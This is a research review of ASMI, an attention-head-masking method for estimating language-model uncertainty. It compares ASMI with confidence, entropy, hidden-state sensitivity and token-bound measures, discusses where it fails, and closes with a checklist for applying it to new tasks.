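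The closest published comparisons leave this question open. *TokUR* varies its noise strength, sampling temperature, treatment of length and how it samples weights across tokens, but it lists no comparison with noise outside attention. Caiado and Hahsler note that most earlier studies do not isolate where dropout acts, and they varied attention and feed-forward dropout separately. They measured the disturbed models' accuracy but did not compare how well the disagreement from each kind of dropout finds errors.

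*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) is more relevant. It uses dropout to make Llama-8B artificially uncertain, then trains probes to recognise that state. Dropout in the attention layers produced better probes than dropout in the feed-forward layers. The difference was clear for probes used before the model answers and slight for those used afterwards. The paper attributes this to the model's ability to process noise normally if it enters earlier in the computation. The result supports some difference between attention and feed-forward layers, but it concerns which noise is good for training probes, whereas ASMI trains no probe and measures disagreement at a single layer.

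The missing experiment would take three steps.

1. Divide the feed-forward units of the chosen layer into 32 random groups and mask each group with some probability. Adjust this probability on development questions until the masked predictions are, on average, as far from the unmasked ones as they are with head masking.
2. Score the same answers with both methods, using equal numbers of runs, and add a version with random noise of matching strength in the residual stream.
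3. Repeat the residual test, this time removing what sequence probability, entropy and the feed-forward score can all predict.

Matching the strength of the perturbations in the first step is essential, because a weak feed-forward perturbation would predict errors less well than head masking regardless of what caused the errors. If head disagreement still predicted errors on context-based questions after the third step, this would support the claim about attention paths. If it no longer predicted them, ASMI would be one of several ways to find predictions that change easily.

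The closed-book questions in TriviaQA offer a further check. If errors on these questions come from unreliable facts in the feed-forward layers, masking feed-forward groups should detect them better than masking heads does. If masking heads also detects errors better on CoQA and SQuAD, the difference would be hard to explain by a general sensitivity to disturbance.

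## When the score fails and how that shows

ASMI can fail because masking changes predictions whether or not they are wrong, or because masking changes almost nothing. Some errors are also stable under masking, so a wrong answer can get a low score that measures stability correctly but misleads the user. Each failure has a warning sign, and some of these signs can be checked without labelled answers.

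### Questions answered from memory

Kim and colleagues expected ASMI to fail on closed-book questions and tested this on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA. Each prompt contained five example questions with answers but no text to consult. The table shows PRR.

| Score | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Semantic Entropy | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
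| ASMI | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Sem-ASMI | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Adapt-ASMI | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

All three variants rank answers far better than chance, but on three of the four models they do worse than MSP, which requires no extra computation. In paired tests on those three models, the best variant trails the best baseline by 0.037 to 0.060. On the fourth, Mistral-7B, the difference is 0.012 and its interval includes zero.

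The scores can look informative even when they fail. On TriviaQA, masking changes many predictions, and fragile answers are wrong more often than stable ones. Users can detect the failure only by comparing the scores with MSP on labelled answers.

Kim and colleagues planned two checks in advance to test whether the method itself caused this result. One was the rerun with 256 tokens per run instead of 64, where Sem-ASMI still trailed MSP by 0.041 (95% interval 0.025 to 0.055).

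The other check used the same 5,000 SQuAD questions with and without their passages. Sem-ASMI was behind MSP by 0.054 without the passages (interval 0.021 to 0.088) and by 0.034 with them (interval from 0.078 behind to 0.010 ahead). The paper calls the second result a tie and concludes that the closed-book failure appears within a single dataset when the passages are removed.

This is weak evidence. The two gaps differ by only 0.020, and if their errors are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −0.035 to 0.075. Sem-ASMI did not beat MSP on SQuAD even with the passages, so it had no advantage to lose when they were removed. Nearly all the answers given without a passage were wrong, which left few right ones to rank. TriviaQA would allow a better test because it comes with documents that contain the answers. An experimenter could supply them and see whether Sem-ASMI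 overtakes MSP.

Kim and colleagues explain the failure with the same argument that led them to predict it. They argue that masking disrupts how the model extracts facts from its feed-forward layers, whether it has learned those facts well or is guessing. They base this on studies of factual recall, such as those by Geva and colleagues in 2021 and Meng and colleagues in 2022.

Two earlier results fit this account. Masking a token's most critical heads easily changes predictions on TriviaQA, yet Sem-ASMI detects no errors there beyond those that confidence and entropy predict. But the team did not test the explanation directly by perturbing the feed-forward layers. The account also does not explain why Sem-ASMI ties with MSP for Mistral-7B.

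A simpler possible reason why masking adds nothing is that sequence probability already contains nearly everything such scores can find, wherever the model stores its facts. Even the best of the 17 baselines beats MSP on TriviaQA by no more than about 0.02. But this explanation would not account for ASMI doing worse than MSP.

For questions without a text, MSP or entropy is the better choice. It is harder to tell when a model has a text but answers from memory. For example, one SQuAD question is about which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50, and a model may be able to answer "Denver Broncos" without the passage. A user can check for this without labels by asking a sample of questions again with the text removed. If most answers stay the same, the model may not be using the text. In systems that fetch a text automatically, the text may also lack the answer, so the question is effectively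 closed-book.

### A model that masking barely affects

Llama-2-7B on BabiQA is the one context-based case where all the ASMI variants fall far behind MSP. The table gives the average MI per token at 60% depth and the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI, right answers | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| MI, wrong answers | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
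| AUROC, ASMI | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, MSP | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

MI is clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones in the two Qwen models, but in Llama-2-7B it is close to zero for both, so the score can hardly rank the answers. The model's answers are proper room names, so blank answers are not the cause this time. Masking a different layer does not solve the problem, since Sem-ASMI's best PRR at any of the four depths is 0.39, compared with 0.58 for MSP.

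Kim and colleagues conclude that the model is too robust to masking. They propose a check that needs no labels: scoring a sample of questions and avoiding ASMI if the average MI is near zero. They call this a candidate check because it rests on one model and one dataset, which they examined after seeing the result. They give no cutoff. Any value between 0.002 and 0.016 (the average for Qwen3-4B) would separate Llama-2-7B from the two Qwen models.

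MI falls as confidence rises, so a low MI does not necessarily mean that the model is robust. For two candidate words, MI is approximately ½p(1 − p)V, where p is the probability of one word and V measures how much masking moves the gap between the two words' scores. If V is 0.4, MI is 0.018 when p is 0.90 but only 0.002 when p is 0.99. These values are close to the averages for Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B, so confidence alone could explain the difference between the models. An experimenter can tell whether robustness or confidence is responsible by recording the gap in every masked run and computing V.

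Masking may not be the only problem. Mean token entropy requires no masking, yet its PRR for Llama-2-7B on BabiQA is only 0.30. For the other three models, entropy's PRR on this dataset is within 0.08 of MSP's. MI tends to rise and fall with entropy, so whatever lowers entropy's PRR for Llama-2-7B may also lower ASMI's.

The check can only rule ASMI out. TriviaQA would pass it because masking changes many predictions there. A model would also pass if masking damaged it the way ordinary dropout damaged the small models, which were reduced to guessing. The team could first test the check on the twelve context-based combinations it has already run. If the check is useful, ASMI should do worst relative to MSP where the average MI is lowest.

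A user who finds an average MI near zero should first confirm that the masking code works, since a mask that never takes effect gives the same result. If the code works and masking heads at other depths doesn't help, MSP is the safer score.

### Confident errors that resist disturbance

Masking attention heads cannot flag an error that the model still makes when those heads are masked. About 35 of Qwen3-4B's 80 confident errors on BabiQA had low Sem-ASMI scores. One researcher has written two papers on whether confident errors are unusually fragile at all.

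Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, starts from the possibility that a model settles on a wrong answer which small disturbances do not dislodge. GPT-4.1-mini answered 532 yes-or-no factual questions from eleven fields and stated its confidence in each answer. On 21% of the questions it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Okutomi then gave questions from this set to three other models and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to their embeddings. The sensitivity of a model to a question is

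S = (distance the hidden state moves) / (distance the embeddings move),

where the hidden state is the model's internal vector for the last token, here at the last layer. Okutomi averaged S over 40 noisy runs per question.

The second paper, *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026), reports this measure for 40 questions that GPT-4.1-mini confidently got right and 40 that it confidently got wrong. The table's last column gives the corresponding relative difference from the first paper. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

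| Model | Right | Wrong | Difference | Difference in the first paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.82 | 17.11 | 0.30 (−0.65 to 1.28) | 2.2% (−2.8 to 7.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.98 | 15.26 | 0.29 (−0.70 to 1.22) | 6.1% (−1.0 to 13.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.51 | 4.51 | 0.00 (−0.32 to 0.32) | 0.4% (−5.9 to 6.9) |

The differences are small and every interval includes zero. Okutomi also varied the noise from 0.0025 to 0.05 on the DeepSeek and Qwen models and found no consistent gap. In two smaller models, TinyLlama-1B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, sensitivity was slightly lower for the confident errors. Rewording the questions moved the hidden state 8% more for the errors in the DeepSeek model and 13% more in Qwen2.5-7B, but this test had only 12 questions per group.

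These results do not rule out a signal as strong as the one that ASMI adds to confidence. The difference for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 (interval about 0.42 to 0.65) if sensitivity is normally distributed. Once the part predicted by confidence and entropy was removed, Sem-ASMI had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60 on context-based questions, which is within that interval.

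Okutomi's first paper treats the two groups as practically equivalent if they differ by less than 10%. That margin is generous because sensitivity in Llama-3.1-8B varies between questions by only about 14% of its average. A 10% difference between the groups would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.70.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4.1-mini's answers define the groups. Llama-3.1-8B may correctly answer a question that GPT-4.1-mini got wrong, in which case Llama's hidden state would belong to a correct answer. Okutomi acknowledges that the experiment does not isolate each model's own errors. The second paper also uses the same question set and three models as the first, so it is not an independent replication.

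Prompting the models to look for missing evidence before answering lowered average sensitivity from 16.97 to 10.15 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.12 to 9.42 in the DeepSeek model, but the gap in sensitivity between confident errors and confident right answers stayed small. So a drop in sensitivity after a change of prompt is not evidence that the answers have become more reliable.

### Movement inside the model and disagreement in its output

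Okutomi measures how far a hidden state moves, whereas ASMI measures how much predictions disagree, and the two can differ greatly. For example, the gap between the scores of "hallway" and "bathroom" depends only on the final vector's position along one direction, the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix. Noise that moves the vector a long way at right angles to that direction leaves the gap unchanged, while a short move along it may change the answer. Okutomi's measure gives the long move the higher score, but ASMI responds only to the short one.

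Hidden states can also indicate uncertainty that the sampled answers don't show. Liang and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was asked a mathematics question. The sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so a method that compares answers would find little uncertainty, but the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

The results of Okutomi and of Kim and colleagues are compatible. Okutomi's questions have no accompanying text, and on such closed-book questions Kim and colleagues also found that fragility added no information about errors beyond what confidence provides. Wen and colleagues' embedding noise also did poorly on false claims in biographies. The positive results for ASMI come from questions with an accompanying text, which Okutomi did not test. Computing both measures for the same model's own answers on CoQA would show whether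 they disagree there.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, measure stability in a third way, without any perturbed runs. Their Token Constraint Bound estimates how far the final vector can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a chosen amount ε:

δ = ε / √(Σ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²).

Here oᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is its row in the output matrix, and μ is the average of all the rows, weighted by probability. A larger δ means a more stable prediction.

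With only two candidate words whose rows are a distance D apart, the formula becomes

δ = ε / (√2 p(1 − p)D).

If ε and D are both 1, δ is 2.8 at a probability of 0.5 and 14.9 at 0.95. For a given pair of words, the bound therefore ranks predictions in the same order as confidence does. With more than two candidates, the bound also depends on how their rows are arranged.

A high bound can also come from a very uncertain prediction. If the probability is spread evenly over many tokens, each token has so little that moving the vector slightly can hardly change any token's probability. Over 309 varied prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens. Over 360 prompts that made Llama-3.1-8B confident, this correlation fell to 0.08, and the bound correlated instead with the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens (0.62). A user therefore needs to know how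 confident the prediction is to interpret a high bound.

Liu and colleagues also describe answers that are stable and wrong. On one school mathematics problem, adding the clarification "7 days" to the question lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% and raised the bound from 8.2 to 47.0. Another prompt, with no worked examples, gave 0% accuracy and a bound of 49,450. The model was more confident in both cases, as the effective number of candidates fell from 1.54 to 1.04 and 1.00. This is a clear example of a confident error, but this single problem does not show that the bound detects anything that confidence misses.

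| Measure | What changes | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASMI | Random heads in one layer are off | Disagreement between predictions | Errors that survive the masking |
| Hidden-state sensitivity | Noise on the embeddings | Distance the hidden state moves | Whether the movement affects the answer |
| Token Constraint Bound | Nothing; a formula estimates the effect of a small change | Room for the final vector to move | Everything before the final vector |

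### Models and tasks without tests

As of early October 2026, no other team seems to have published a replication of ASMI. The original results cover base models of up to 8 billion parameters and answers with a median length of 3 to 18 tokens. Kim and colleagues list instruction-tuned models, open-ended answers and reasoning as future work.

Instruction tuning changes what individual heads do, according to research that the team cites, so the best depth and a safe mask rate may change too. Chat models tend to put a short answer in a full sentence, and the stable words around the answer lower the average score. A simple first test would be to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on CoQA. The experimenter should give both versions the same answers to score. Otherwise, a difference in the answers could be mistaken for a difference in how the method performs.

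The score is more likely to fail on long answers, because averaging over tokens can hide a fragile one. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), scores based on token probabilities reached an AUROC of only 0.56 on 60 open-ended questions about images that required answers of several sentences. Three methods that compare the meanings of several outputs reached 0.72 to 0.75. ASMI also averages over tokens, so it could lose accuracy in the same way, although the sample is small and these models process images as well as text.

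Averaging may not remove the effect of length. *U-Space* (2026) cites evidence that several scores nominally normalised for length still depend on it, so users should check whether the score rises or falls with answer length. For long answers, scoring each sentence or factual claim separately is probably more useful than giving the whole text one score.

The score can also miss mistakes in a model's reasoning. Suppose a model makes an arithmetic mistake in its third step, writes a total of 42, and repeats 42 as its final answer. In every masked run, the model reads the original reasoning, so it only has to copy 42 at the end. The final answer looks stable however doubtful the third step was. Any sign of fragility would have to appear at the mistake itself, and an average over hundreds of tokens could hide it.

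Sem-ASMI's lead over the best free score is smaller with Qwen3-8B than with Qwen3-4B, falling from 0.07 to 0.02 on CoQA and from 0.10 to 0.02 on BabiQA. The evidence on model size comes only from these two models, which is too few to establish a trend, but it gives no reason to expect a larger lead with larger models. Tests on bigger models of the same family would show whether the lead disappears.

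The score needs a separate test on mixture-of-experts models, since none of the four models in the ASMI study is of this type. In these models, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many separate networks, called experts, and a small router uses each token's vector to choose a few of them. Masking a head changes the vector, which may lead the router to choose different experts. The prediction could then change abruptly for a reason that has little to do with how many heads support the answer. To measure this effect, an experimenter could make every masked run use the experts chosen in the unmasked run, then compare the scores with those from ordinary masked runs.

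### A checklist for a new task

1. Remove the supplied text from a sample of prompts. If most answers stay the same, or if there is no text to begin with, use MSP or entropy.
2. Check that the masked model still answers nearly as accurately as the unmasked one. If it does not, lower the mask rate.
3. Compute the average MI on a few hundred unlabelled questions. If it is close to zero, check the code and try other depths. If it stays there, use MSP.
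4. Label a sample of answers, ideally about 1,000, and compare Sem-ASMI with MSP, perplexity and mean token entropy on the same answers. Without a clear lead in a paired test, the masked runs are not worth their cost.
5. Among the confident answers, count the errors with low Sem-ASMI scores. If these are costly, add a check that does not depend on fragility, such as comparing the answer with the source text.
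6. Compare the scores of short and long answers that are equally accurate. If the scores differ, rank answers only against others of similar length.
7. Repeat the checks whenever the model, the prompt or the form of the answers changes.
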